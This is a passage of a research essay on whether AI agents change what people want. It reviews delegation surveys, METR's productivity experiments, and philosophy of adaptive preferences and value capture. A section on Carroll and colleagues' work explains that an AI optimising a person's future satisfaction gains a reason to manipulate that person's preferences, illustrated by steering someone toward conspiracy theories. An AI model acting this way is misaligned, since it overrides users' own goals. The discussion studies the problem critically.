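Some participants seemed to find out what they wanted. One said that at the start "you may not know what you really want". Another asked for Mexican-style art, and the tool suggested an Aztec style, which the participant had not thought of but liked and used. This participant may have discovered something closer to what they were after, or just accepted an attractive suggestion that was one click away. Two participants felt they were selecting the system's ideas more than creating their own.

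Wen and colleagues compared two complete tools, so they can't say which feature made the difference. Most participants had a background in computing, and four of the five raters had also taken part in the study, although they did not know which tool produced each image. Several participants said they would still use ChatGPT when they had a clear picture in mind. A set of alternatives seems most useful to people whose goal is still vague, but it can also steer them most easily.

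### What people keep when originality pays

*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two randomised trials that tested whether people accept AI output mainly out of habit, in which case changing what they gained from the work would make little difference. In one trial, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the other, 400 people wrote a product pitch for a digital camera. Half the participants in each trial had an AI assistant, which they had to use at least once. Each trial also assigned participants at random to one of two bonuses. One was for originality and was paid only for the most original entries, and the other was for technical quality and was paid to everyone who met the standard.

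The researchers estimated how much AI text people kept by finding word sequences in the final version that had first appeared in the assistant's output, excluding any that the person had already typed in the request. For the camera pitches, the median share of AI text was 87% among people rewarded for quality and 67% among people rewarded for originality. The pitches of those rewarded for originality also differed more from one another. The stories showed a similar tendency, but the difference in variety was not statistically significant.

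People who sought originality still used the assistant but kept less of what it wrote, and much of the extra variety seems to have come from their own editing. Their work was still less varied than that of people who wrote without AI, and it scored somewhat lower on technical quality.

How much AI text people keep therefore depends on what they are trying to achieve. Someone rewarded for quality may have good reason to keep most of an AI draft, because participants with AI produced technically better writing. Keeping a lot of AI text does not by itself mean that someone gave up on what they wanted. However, the comparison of how much text people kept was exploratory, and the two bonuses differed in how competitive they were as well as in what they rewarded.

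Participants were almost always dissatisfied with the assistant's first draft, and most edited it or asked for another. Even those who kept a lot of AI text tended to describe the result as their own, saying they had adapted it to their voice or taste. This sense of ownership is weak evidence that they got what they originally wanted, because changing a few phrases can make someone feel that a story is theirs even if they would never have planned it.

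### Settling for a result or finding a better aim

People who accept a result they didn't ask for may have settled for it or may have found a better aim. Those who settle still want what they wanted before, but have lost sight of it or decided it isn't worth more effort. Those who find a better aim have learned something that makes the original request less attractive. People in either group may say they are happy with the result, and the agent's log will show the same request and result in both cases.

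An experiment could begin to separate them. Suppose 300 shop owners write down what they want before using an agent, and all of them accept a result that differs from their request. Researchers then randomly divide them into three groups of 100 and ask whether they want to keep the result or go back to the original request.

| What the owners learn before they choose | Go back to the original request |
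|---|---|
| Nothing new | 10 |
| What they wrote at the start | 30 |
| What they wrote at the start, and that going back will take them no further effort | 55 |

After the reminder, 20 more owners out of 100 go back to their original request, apparently because they had lost sight of what they wanted. Another 25 go back once doing so takes no effort. These owners had settled knowingly, much like the users in Castro and colleagues' model who accept a less suitable letter because explaining more isn't worth the trouble. The remaining 45 keep the result even when they could have the original without any effort. Some have probably found a better aim, while others may just be attached to what they already have.

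The reasons people give could help distinguish those who have a new aim from those who have only accepted the result. If a shop owner says "Most of the customers who left were costing us money," the owner has learned something that the shop's records can confirm, whereas "It looks professional" would justify almost any result. Later behaviour could also help, because an owner with a new aim should be willing to reject other work that doesn't serve it and should still hold that aim a month later.

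Researchers could also vary which result people see first. Some owners could first receive a dashboard and others a set of emails to lapsed customers, before everyone sees both. If each group prefers whatever it saw first, the order is influencing the choice more than anything the owners have learned. Even if a preference is stable and well-reasoned, whether the change in preference was an improvement remains an open philosophical question, because the agent helped bring it about.

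All these tests need a record of what people wanted before the agent produced anything. Jo and Raghavan's trial came close to providing one, because writers had up to five minutes to outline a story before they could use the assistant. The researchers studied how much the finished stories differed from one another, but comparing each story with its outline would show how far people moved from their plans. Asking the writers which version they would rather have written would help show whether they had settled.

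## Whether people delegate what they wanted to delegate

The shop owner would probably most like to be rid of the awkward phone calls, but hands over the sales analysis instead. People can want to hand over a task they think is important. The owner may dread the calls and still believe they matter most. Surveys of what people would like to delegate therefore can't show whether anyone's goals have changed, but they can help show whether agents are taking over the work people want to lose or the work agents happen to do well.

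### What workers want agents to take over

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues at Stanford University (2025) surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The survey covered 844 computer-based tasks from the US government's O*NET database. For each task, workers who did it rated how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if the system could do all of it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). Before answering, workers talked about their jobs in a short recorded interview and considered whether they enjoyed the task and whether automating it might threaten their job.

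The average answer was above the midpoint for 46.1% of tasks. Strong feelings were rare, with averages of 4 or more for about 7% of tasks and 2 or less for about 6%. Workers in arts, design and media were the most protective of their work, and only 17.1% of their tasks scored above the midpoint. One of them wanted help with the tedious parts of the workflow but specified "No content creation".

Workers who wanted at least a moderate amount of automation could choose more than one reason for wanting it. In 69% of these responses, they said it would free up their time for high-value work. They cited repetitive work in just under half of the responses and stress in a quarter.

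The researchers also asked 52 AI experts how much of each task agents could already do. Combining the two sets of ratings gives four groups of tasks.

| | Agents can do it | Agents can't yet do it |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers want to hand it over** | "Green Light" | "R&D Opportunity" |
| **Workers want to keep it** | "Red Light" | "Low Priority" |

Workers' wishes and agents' abilities had a rank correlation of only 0.17, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. If people delegated whatever agents did best, they would hand over many tasks they wanted to keep and still have to do many they didn't want. The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, because the experts who rated agents' abilities agreed only moderately, and noisy ratings weaken a correlation. Their ratings also describe the agents of early 2025. Agents have since become much more capable, so they can probably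 now do some of the tasks that workers wanted to delegate but couldn't, as well as some that workers wanted to keep.

Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) or tasks whose automation made them worry about their jobs (−0.22). They wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary on 47.5% of tasks, the same level on 26.9%, and less on the remaining quarter.

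### Booking a trip and coping with distress

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults an almost identical question between April and July 2026, about everyday life as well as work. Each person considered nine imagined scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life, drawn at random from a set of 45.

On a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it), people were most willing to hand over travel (an average of 2.40) and communication (2.37), and least willing to hand over mental health and emotional support (1.51). People disagreed sharply in some areas, such as personal finance, where 19% of answers were "none" and 17% were "the entire amount".

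Work tasks averaged 1.96, almost exactly the midpoint. The Stanford workers' answers had also centred near the midpoint a year earlier, but the two surveys used different tasks and different kinds of participants, so the similarity doesn't establish that people's wishes stayed the same while agents improved.

Trust was the strongest predictor of how much people wanted to delegate. With other differences accounted for, people who trusted the agent one point more on a five-point scale wanted about half a point more automation. Those who expected to save money also wanted slightly more, and those who worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling wanted slightly less. Privacy concerns made no detectable difference once the researchers took the other factors into account.

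People who had already used AI for a task wanted to hand over more of it, by about 0.16 points. They may have tried AI because they already wanted to delegate the task, or trying it may have made them want to. If trying an agent changes what people want to delegate, a survey of people who already use agents can't show what they wanted beforehand. Most participants used AI regularly, and more than half used language models at least daily.

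Many participants wanted to share a task instead of handing it over. They wrote 2,156 descriptions of how they would want the AI to work, and asked for help or collaboration in 66% of them, for the AI to do the work itself in 48%, and for both in 26%. One person wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues call this preference "bounded autonomy". However, participants explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override what the AI did in only 8.8% of the descriptions. Participants weren't asked about approval, so others may have taken it for granted, or they may not think about it until an agent does something they dislike.

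### Whether AI takes the enjoyable work

If people want to keep the tasks they enjoy, it matters whether AI is good at those tasks. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) asked 202 US workers to rate 171 tasks they knew well on what makes work meaningful, such as creativity, freedom, happiness and relationships with other people. The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, imitate workers and rate 10,131 tasks in the same way.

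Researchers compared tasks with high and low exposure to AI. A task is exposed if current or near-future AI could plausibly do it or speed it up a lot. They judged this using an index that links tasks to AI patents. Exposed tasks scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom to decide how to do the work. Less exposed tasks involved more emotional awareness, face-to-face contact and relationship building. The exposed tasks included preparing an art director's first layouts and an actuary's probability tables for natural disasters, while the less exposed tasks included counselling students.

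The differences may be small, because Ranjit and colleagues counted any statistically significant gap of at least 0.1 points on a five-point scale, although they found larger gaps within some sectors. GPT-4o's ratings typically differed from a worker's by about 1.1 points, not much more than workers' ratings differed from each other. Random errors of that size largely cancel out over thousands of tasks, but if GPT-4o consistently rated exposed work as too creative, that error would not. When the researchers used only the human ratings, the creativity result disappeared, but the results for happiness and freedom remained.

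The finding is concerning because workers in the Stanford survey wanted to keep doing the tasks they enjoyed. But exposure means only that AI could do a task, and people may choose not to delegate it.

### What people actually hand over

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues tested how well exposure predicts use. They used four waves of a nationally representative survey of US workers, conducted between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker saw a list of the ten most important tasks in their occupation and reported which ones they did regularly and which of those they did with generative AI.

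The exposure scores explained between 7% and 44% of the variation in AI use across tasks, and between 5% and 53% across occupations, depending on the score. Workers used AI for clerical and administrative tasks less than the scores predicted. Bick and colleagues suggest that these workers may have limited technical skills or face rules about compliance and data privacy. Workers used AI more than predicted in work with a lot of autonomy, where they may face fewer obstacles and have more to gain from producing more.

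This pattern doesn't fit well with why the Stanford workers often wanted to automate work, which was that it was repetitive. Clerical work is also repetitive, but the people who do it may not be free to hand it over. People with more autonomy can delegate more easily, even if others want to more.

Use also varies between people who do similar work. In most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use generative AI, a pattern Bick and colleagues call "widespread but shallow". A theory based only on what AI does well can't explain why one accountant uses it for a task and another doesn't.

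*One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports a July survey of 1,106 employed US adults, conducted with the polling company Ipsos. The survey covered ten common work tasks. Among people who did each task, the share using AI for it ranged from 25% for maintaining records to 57% for designing computer systems or software. Record keeping is again a task that one might expect people to want to delegate.

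Most respondents said AI helped with only part of a task. For designing systems or software, 10% said AI did all or nearly all of the work, and fewer than 7% said so for any other task. Workers reported saving time on 37% of the tasks where AI did part of the work and 53% of those where it did most or all of it. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before. Workers used 66% of the AI's output with at most minor edits, which suggests they found it usable but doesn't show that it served their original purpose.

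One in five respondents said AI now handled all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team had previously given to a colleague or contractor. These are the clearest cases of people delegating what they wanted to delegate, because they were already handing the work to someone else. Even here, replacing a person with an AI could affect the result, because a colleague who has to spend two days on a sales report might ask what it is for.

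Shao and colleagues found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, in December 2024 and January 2025. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people work in those occupations. It also depends on guessing people's occupations from their conversations, which Bick and colleagues show is unreliable. In one dataset, more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing written materials, a task that O*NET lists only for occupations employing 2.4% of workers. A lawyer who asks for help tidying up a contract could easily be counted as an editor. Bick and colleagues also examined the Claude data and found that no two of their datasets matched closely on which tasks people used AI for.

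### Developers who kept tasks out of an experiment

Experiments can measure the effect of AI more directly, but only if participants are willing to go without AI. In a February update, the research nonprofit METR (2026) describes running into this problem. Its first experiment, in early 2025, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025, collecting data on more than 800 tasks across 143 software projects from 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first experiment.

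Developers listed tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers then recorded how long each task took. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new participants took an estimated 4% less. The confidence intervals were wide, from 38% less time to 9% more for returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for new participants.

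METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because developers avoided working without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 by hand. Another said working without AI was like walking across a city after getting used to Uber. Some were also less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

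Holding back tasks can greatly distort the result. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 10 hours each by hand and 9 with AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI saves about 25% of the time across all ten tasks. If the developer submits only the first nine, the experiment measures a saving of 10%. METR therefore believes its estimates are probably too low.

Some developers also told METR that they now attempted different types of task that suited AI's strengths. This is fairly direct evidence that their choice of tasks changed, because they were describing their own choices. METR doesn't report how many developers said this or what they stopped doing. A developer who writes more tests and fixes fewer obscure bugs may still have the same goal of making the software reliable.

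METR also noticed that the quality of finished work could differ with and without AI, for example in how much documentation developers wrote. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR concluded that differences in time might not represent differences in value, partly because developers had changed the kinds of task they did.

### How 18 hours saved can be worth one

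Comparing how long a task takes with and without an agent can overstate the agent's benefit, because the person might never have done the task by hand. For example, a tool for displaying test results might take a developer 20 hours to build by hand and 2 hours with an agent. If the developer was willing to spend at most 3 hours on it, they would not have built it without the agent, so the agent did not save them 18 hours. They spent 2 hours on something worth 3 hours of their time, a gain of 1 hour.

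In a May note, METR (2026) distinguishes three measures of how much AI helps. The first is how much faster people could do the tasks they chose before they had AI. The second is how much more value they produce when they are free to choose different tasks. The third is how much faster they do their new tasks with AI than they could by hand. Under certain assumptions, the gain in value lies between the two speedups.

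One of METR's examples is a software engineer with an eight-hour day who writes documents and pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. A document always takes an hour. A pull request takes five hours by hand and one with AI. The value of the day's work is

value = √(number of documents × number of pull requests),

so the engineer needs some of each. Without AI, the best plan is 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request, which has a value of 1.79. With AI, it is 4 of each, with a value of 4.

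| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do the old tasks | 8 hours | 4.8 hours | 1.67 times |
| Value of a day's work | 1.79 | 4 | 2.24 times |
| Time to do the new tasks | 24 hours | 8 hours | 3 times |

The first measure, time saved on old tasks, is too low because it ignores the benefit of writing more pull requests now that each one takes less time. The third, time saved on new tasks, is too high because nobody would have spent 24 hours doing that mix of work by hand. For the 20-hour tool, the three measures are 0 hours saved on old tasks, a gain of 1 hour, and 18 hours saved on new tasks.

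METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick, and that adds much less value than the time it appears to save. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), the mathematical companion to the note, shows that time saved can overstate the gain from such tasks by any factor. If the developer's tool would have taken 200 hours by hand, the apparent saving would be 198 hours, but the gain would still be worth 1 hour.

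One of the two researchers began building personal apps once an AI agent could produce a working one from a single request. The gain felt enormous because work that would have taken months now took minutes. But the researcher had built almost no personal apps before, which suggests that the apps were worth little compared with the effort of building them.

A developer's decision not to build a tool by hand sets only an upper limit on the tool's value to them. If it would have taken 20 hours, it was presumably worth less than 20 hours of their time, but it could have been worth 19. Building it in 2 hours with an agent would then be a gain of 17 hours, nearly as large as the 18 hours saved. To find out the actual value, someone has to ask the developer how many hours the tool was worth.

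The claim that value lies between the other two measures also assumes that people choose the most valuable tasks and judge correctly how much AI helps with each. If they choose badly, the gain in value can be smaller than the lowest measure. The shop owner who replaced the interviews with five overrated agent tasks saved much time on each task but ended the month with less value than before.

In METR's second experiment, developers held back the tasks on which AI helped most, which made the time savings look too small. But they might never have done some of those tasks by hand, in which case the time savings would overstate the value of AI.

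### How far apart speed and value are

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent said AI made them 3 times as fast. METR also asked in three different ways how AI changed the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI. For example, it asked how long they would have taken to produce equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of them without AI their team would need to hire to replace them.

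METR had predicted this difference, reasoning that people take on tasks that AI makes quick but that aren't especially valuable. Its example is a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer by hand but doesn't matter much to the project. The survey doesn't prove that this explains the gap, since people may find it easier to imagine working faster than to put a number on value. The participants were a convenience sample, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

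Even the estimates of value may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who reported that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable on two or more questions. It could find public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

Records of agent use point to the same problem. METR (2026) also examined 5,305 sessions that seven of its staff had in January with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model's estimates of how long the work would have taken by hand implied that individual staff members were about 1.5 to 13 times as fast on these tasks. One person then reviewed eight pull requests and judged that the equivalent of three and a half would not have existed without AI. This work made up about 47% of the time the eight would have taken by hand. Anthropic's staff had put the share of such work at 27%, but METR's figure is based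 on one person's judgment of only eight pull requests.

Large gains can remain after allowing for all this. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimated what this meant for the value of their research. If coding used to take up half of a researcher's time and nothing else became faster, a standard economic model gives

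gain in research output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times.

The gain is much smaller than eightfold because more code is of limited use without more ideas, experiments and discussion. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times, although others at METR disagree with the assumptions and conclusion.

Kwa also gives several reasons why the true figure could be lower. AI may write longer code to do the same job. Staff at METR produce a lot of "barely useful code" that they would not have written by hand, such as a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another. Someone once redid a project's entire statistical method for a single check. People may also write code with AI because it is fun. A developer whom METR invited back for its second experiment wanted to help but did not want to give up AI, explaining, "I really like using AI!"

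Enjoyment makes it harder to tell whether people delegate what they wanted to. An open-source developer who spends a free afternoon building an unnecessary tool may have wanted only to enjoy the afternoon. An employee who does the same at work may produce little for the employer but still have wanted to do it. The Stanford workers who hoped to free up time for high-value work would have more reason to be disappointed if they spent that time building unnecessary tools.

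### The missing record of people's goals

None of these studies recorded the same people's goals before and after they started using agents. METR came closest, observing ten developers in early 2025 and again later that year, but it recorded their tasks and how long these took without asking about their overall goals. Wheeler and colleagues call for studies that follow people over time to find out whether they keep the same limits on AI's authority after seeing agents succeed or fail.

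METR wants to repeat its survey with the same participants. The median respondent said AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and expected this to reach 2.5 times by March 2027, so a repeat could test the forecast. It would not show whether participants' views of what is valuable had changed, because METR defines value as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable" when they answer. Someone who has come to care more about dashboards will rate a month of building them highly, even if they would have called that month wasted a year earlier.

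## When a changed goal is a loss and when it is learning

A shop owner who is happy to have replaced the phone calls with a dashboard may have found a better goal or may have settled for less. Philosophers and psychologists debated such changes long before AI agents existed, and their work suggests questions that can help tell the two cases apart.

### The case that nothing is lost

An optimist could argue that a new option cannot hurt a person who chooses well, since nobody has to use an agent. On this view, when one kind of work becomes easier, it makes sense to do more of it. People also often don't know what they want until they see what is possible, so a goal that changes after an agent has shown them something is probably better.

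Psychology offers some support for the point about easier work. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people have wants at several levels, from passing urges to lasting values, and that they often keep a goal while changing how they pursue it. The developers who told METR that they now attempted tasks suited to AI may have done this, as may an owner who builds a dashboard to keep customers.

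There is also evidence that people find out what they want by seeing examples. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. Each person answered questions about ten features, such as price, neckline and material. When they didn't know what they wanted, they could ask for examples or a technical explanation, and everyone did so at least once. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after reading an explanation. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) describes a similar process in writing, where someone who wants a poem about "an animal" reads one about a dog and realises they want the poem to be about a pet. According to *AcCoRD* (2026), direct questions cannot bring out preferences like these because the preferences form only after the agent has shown the person the relevant information.

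The optimist's argument works for some shop owners but not others. To choose well, an owner must know how useful interviews with lost customers are, and the owner who overrated the agent's tasks in the ten-hour example did not know this. What owners learn depends on what the agent shows them. Saracay and colleagues also tested five AI models as shopping agents for simulated customers, who had to learn which features mattered to them before they could recognise the right item. No model led customers to the right item more than 56% of the time, largely because the customers learned too little about what they wanted. Similarly, an owner whose agent offers only dashboards may learn which dashboard they prefer without learning how useful the interviews are.

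The simulation also assumes that each customer has an ideal item in mind from the start, so any preference the agent brings out is genuine by definition. In the sweater study, the researchers counted any stated preference as a success. Neither result can show whether people already had a preference or formed it because of the example they saw.

### Whether there was a settled goal to lose

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews experiments in which people's preferences changed with how researchers asked about them. In one, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people at a Las Vegas casino pairs of bets, using chips worth 25 cents each. The two bets in a typical pair had the same average payoff.

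| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12, to win 12 chips | 1 in 12, to lose 24 chips | 9 chips |
| Riskier bet | 2 in 12, to win 79 chips | 10 in 12, to lose 5 chips | 9 chips |

Participants split about evenly when choosing between these two bets. But when they later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one, about 88% priced the riskier bet higher, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet.

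People who put a higher price on the riskier of two bets but prefer the safer one can lose money without playing either. An experimenter can sell them the riskier bet at their high price, let them swap it for the safer one, buy that back at their low price, and start again. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding that people reverse their preferences in this way, but the reversals persisted after they had ruled out 13 possible objections.

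One explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the sums of money in a bet. When researchers replaced the cash with prizes such as a week's cinema pass, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Writing a request to an agent might similarly draw the shop owner's attention to things a computer can process, such as order dates. That is an extrapolation, since none of these experiments involved agents.

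In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering, particularly when a choice is complex and unfamiliar. In a later book with the same title, Lichtenstein and Slovic add that people use whatever cues are available, including misleading ones.

This partly supports the optimist. An owner who had never decided whether the calls mattered more than better sales data had no ranking for the agent to overturn. But the wish to keep customers is simpler and more familiar, and the experiments give little reason to doubt that the owner had it. A person without a settled view is also easier to steer. Slovic cites the view that people who design surveys about environmental values are like "architects" rather than "archaeologists", because their questions help build the values they measure.

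Experimenters eventually eliminated the reversals in markets where people chose repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. A shop owner can get quick feedback on a new checkout page but may never find out what the interviews would have shown.

### Wanting less of what is out of reach

In Aesop's fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the story to introduce adaptive preferences, which people form by unconsciously adjusting their wants to what they think they can have. The fox no longer wants the grapes, so going without them frustrates no wish. But it stopped wanting them only because it could not have them, so its contentment is poor evidence that it has lost nothing.

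Elster's argument applies only when limits on a person's options caused the change and the person did not make it deliberately. He does not make this objection to people who knowingly fit their aims to their circumstances. For example, an owner with no time for interviews this month might decide to aim for a clearer returns page and be content with that.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, distinguishes the two cases by asking whether the explanation for a preference works only if the person is unaware of it. The fox could not go on believing the grapes were sour if it knew it believed this only because they were too high. The owner can openly say that they chose the returns page because they lacked time.

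Elster's argument does not fit most delegation well, because an agent doesn't stop the owner from making the phone calls. It would better fit an owner who dreads the calls, keeps putting them off, and starts to say that customers never tell the truth on the phone anyway. If the owner believes this because of the dread, they are in much the same position as the fox.

Agents can also make possible things that people had stopped wanting because they couldn't have them. Someone who couldn't write code might have decided years ago that they had no interest in running an online shop, then discover that they like the idea once an agent can build one. In that case, Elster's argument counts in favour of agents.

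### When a measure takes over

In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a relative's holiday in Europe with two friends who wore Fitbits, which count steps. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily targets. Nguyen suspects they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

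Value capture happens when a person with rich or still-developing values meets a simplified version of them, often a number, and lets it dominate their decisions without adapting it to their own circumstances. Nguyen cites research on applicants to American law schools, who once had to think about what they wanted from a legal career. After a magazine began ranking the schools, most applicants seemed to care directly about getting into the highest-ranked one.

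A person may not notice that their values have changed. In what Nguyen calls application capture, an academic still claims to care about truth and understanding but judges each article by its citation count. Using a measure is not value capture if the person remains in charge of it. Someone can count steps for a few months, ask whether they feel healthier, and stop counting if they don't.

People often welcome value capture, since a clear target is motivating and easy to explain to others. Nguyen accepts that it can be worthwhile, but argues that people still lose something even when they consent to it. Nguyen assumes that people do better with values they have adjusted in light of experience, and that adopting a ready-made value means giving up that adjustment. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, for example, trying to master harder and harder climbs was miserable. Looking for elegant climbs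 instead made the trips restful and happy.

In the shop, application capture is the closest match to goal substitution. The owner might still want loyal customers but judge each week by the number of customers with "no order in 90 days", the definition of a lost customer. The owner could improve that figure by sending everyone a discount on day 89, including people who were about to order anyway.

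With agents, it is less safe to assume that the measure stays fixed. Nguyen focuses on measures set by large institutions, which have to be rigid so that the institution can compare many people. A Fitbit's owner cannot change how it counts steps, but a shop owner can ask an agent in one sentence to define a measure differently, though the shop owner still has to notice that the old definition is misleading. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen includes being "near a technology" among the situations that can lead to value capture, so the idea extends to agents, although the evidence comes mainly from rankings and other institutional measures.

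### When an agent can change what a person wants

Suppose a company designs an agent to do what the shop owner wants. If working with the agent changes what the owner wants, the designers have to decide which of the owner's preferences should count.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. AI developers usually represent what a person wants with a fixed reward function, which gives each action a score. Carroll and colleagues let the scores depend on the person's state of mind, which can change over time and which the AI's actions can influence.

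In an invented example of the difficulty, the owner could spend the year on customer interviews or on dashboards. The table shows each plan's score out of 10.

| Preferences used to judge the year | Interviews | Dashboards |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's before using the agent | 8 | 5 |
| The owner's after a year of dashboards | 4 | 9 |
| The owner's on reflection, with all the relevant facts | 7 | 6 |

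Suppose the owner's preferences change only if they spend the year on dashboards. At the end of the year, they would rate a year of interviews 8 and a year of dashboards 9. An agent designed to maximise the owner's satisfaction at the end of the year would therefore choose dashboards, although the owner would prefer interviews both beforehand and on reflection.

Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no course of action is best according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. Their example is Bob, who does not want an AI to show him conspiracy theories but would always want to see them if he became a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100. An AI that adds up his ratings as he gives them would record a net gain of 100 after three exposures.

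Most people would probably side with the earlier Bob. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe a case where the influence seems desirable. In the shop, the dashboards might have taught the owner that the departing customers were costing the shop money. The first two rows of the table could stay the same, but on reflection the owner would now prefer the dashboards. So we can't tell from the earlier and later scores alone which preferences deserve more weight.

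The researchers compare eight rules for deciding what an AI should do, and find that each can either encourage unwanted influence or make the AI too cautious to be useful. Using the person's final preferences gives the AI a reason to manipulate them. Using their initial preferences can hold them to views they would otherwise outgrow. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly objects that anchoring people to their current values may prevent experiences that would change those values.

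A more cautious rule allows the AI to act only if the result is at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Without the agent, the owner would have done the interviews, which they initially rate 8. They initially rate the dashboards only 5, so the agent could not build them under this rule, even if the owner would have learned something important from them.

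The definition of outcome drift relies on the preferences an owner would have on reflection, but nobody can observe what a fully informed and unbiased owner would want. Carroll and colleagues doubt that real people can become fully informed and unbiased, or that a person necessarily has one true set of preferences. Their examples prove that the rules can fail, but don't measure how often AI changes what people want.

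Changes in belief are easier to judge. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when a person's preference changes only because they have learned about the world, this should generally not count as a change in what they want. For example, a shop owner who learns that some customers are unprofitable and stops serving them may have wanted a profitable shop all along.

### Three tests and where they fail

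*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which examines changes in people's moral preferences, argues that separating legitimate changes from illegitimate ones requires understanding what caused them. Three questions can help find the cause, and the table applies them to four owners who have given up on the phone calls.

| Why the owner gave up on the calls | Did they learn something about the goal's worth? | Would they go back if the calls took no more effort than the dashboard? | Do they endorse the change once someone describes it? |
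|---|---|---|---|
| The customers who left were costing the shop money | Yes | No | Yes |
| The calls would take a week | No | Yes | Yes |
| They dread the calls and have convinced themselves that customers lie on the phone | No | No | Probably not |
| They now judge the shop by the dashboard | No | Perhaps | Perhaps |

The first owner has learned something. The second has compromised, perhaps sensibly, but still wants what the calls would have given them. The third resembles the fox. The fourth is hard to classify, because someone may wholeheartedly embrace a measure that has replaced their earlier values.

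Asking what the owner learned works only if the information is accurate and reasonably complete. The agent's analysis could be wrong, or it could be right about how much the departing customers returned but miss how many friends they sent to the shop. A person can also change for the better without learning a new fact about the world. Nguyen's new approach to climbing, for example, came from noticing which days were enjoyable.

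Asking whether someone would return to their original goal if it took no more effort or money than the new one tests whether they still want it. Someone who would return has not necessarily made a mistake by changing goals. Many people who fly economy would choose first class if it cost the same, but they are right to save the money.

An owner who would not go back has not necessarily gained anything. They may be like the fox in the fable, who still believes the grapes he could not reach are sour, or they may have grown attached to what they chose. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their original preference was weak. Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, proves that under certain conditions, a series of apparent improvements will not lead people back to where they started, even if their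 preferences change. This rules out one kind of inconsistency, but it does not show that the owner has gained, because someone who grows attached to whatever they have would not return to the start either.

The question about endorsement builds on Colburn's account of hidden influence. Someone could tell the owner, "You stopped planning the calls after the agent built a dashboard in an hour," and ask whether they are happy with that. A yes would not be enough, because the conspiracy theorist Bob would also endorse what happened to him. Colburn discusses a similar problem raised by the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman brought up to obey her husband disapproves of her own reluctance to wash the dishes. Her upbringing may have produced the disapproval, so it can't show that she would have chosen obedience for herself. Colburn therefore requires a person's judgement to be both favourable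 and free of hidden influence.

Describing the change can also alter the owner's answer. In one of Colburn's examples, a cinema flashes adverts for ice cream too briefly for the audience to notice. People who learn about the adverts may reject their craving for ice cream, or they may think of other reasons to want it, which then become part of the explanation for the craving.

The wording used to describe a change also affects how people judge it. People judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the odds are the same. Similarly, a business owner may approve of a change described as "using data to improve customer retention" but have doubts when the same change is described as "you stopped talking to your customers".

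## What agents do now when a request and its purpose differ

When the shop owner asks for a dashboard, an agent could just build it, ask what it is for, or build it and mention that phoning a few lost customers might reveal more. AI developers publish rules relevant to this choice, and researchers have begun to record what agents do in practice.

### What OpenAI wants its models to do

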